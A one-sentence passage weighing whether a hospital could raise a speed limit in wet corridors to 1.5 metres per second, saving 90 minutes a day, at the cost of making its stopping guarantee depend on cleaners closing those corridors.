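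If the hospital relied on cleaners to close wet corridors, it could raise the limit back to 1.5 metres per second and save the 90 minutes a day, but the guarantee of stopping in time would then also depend on the cleaners closing them.
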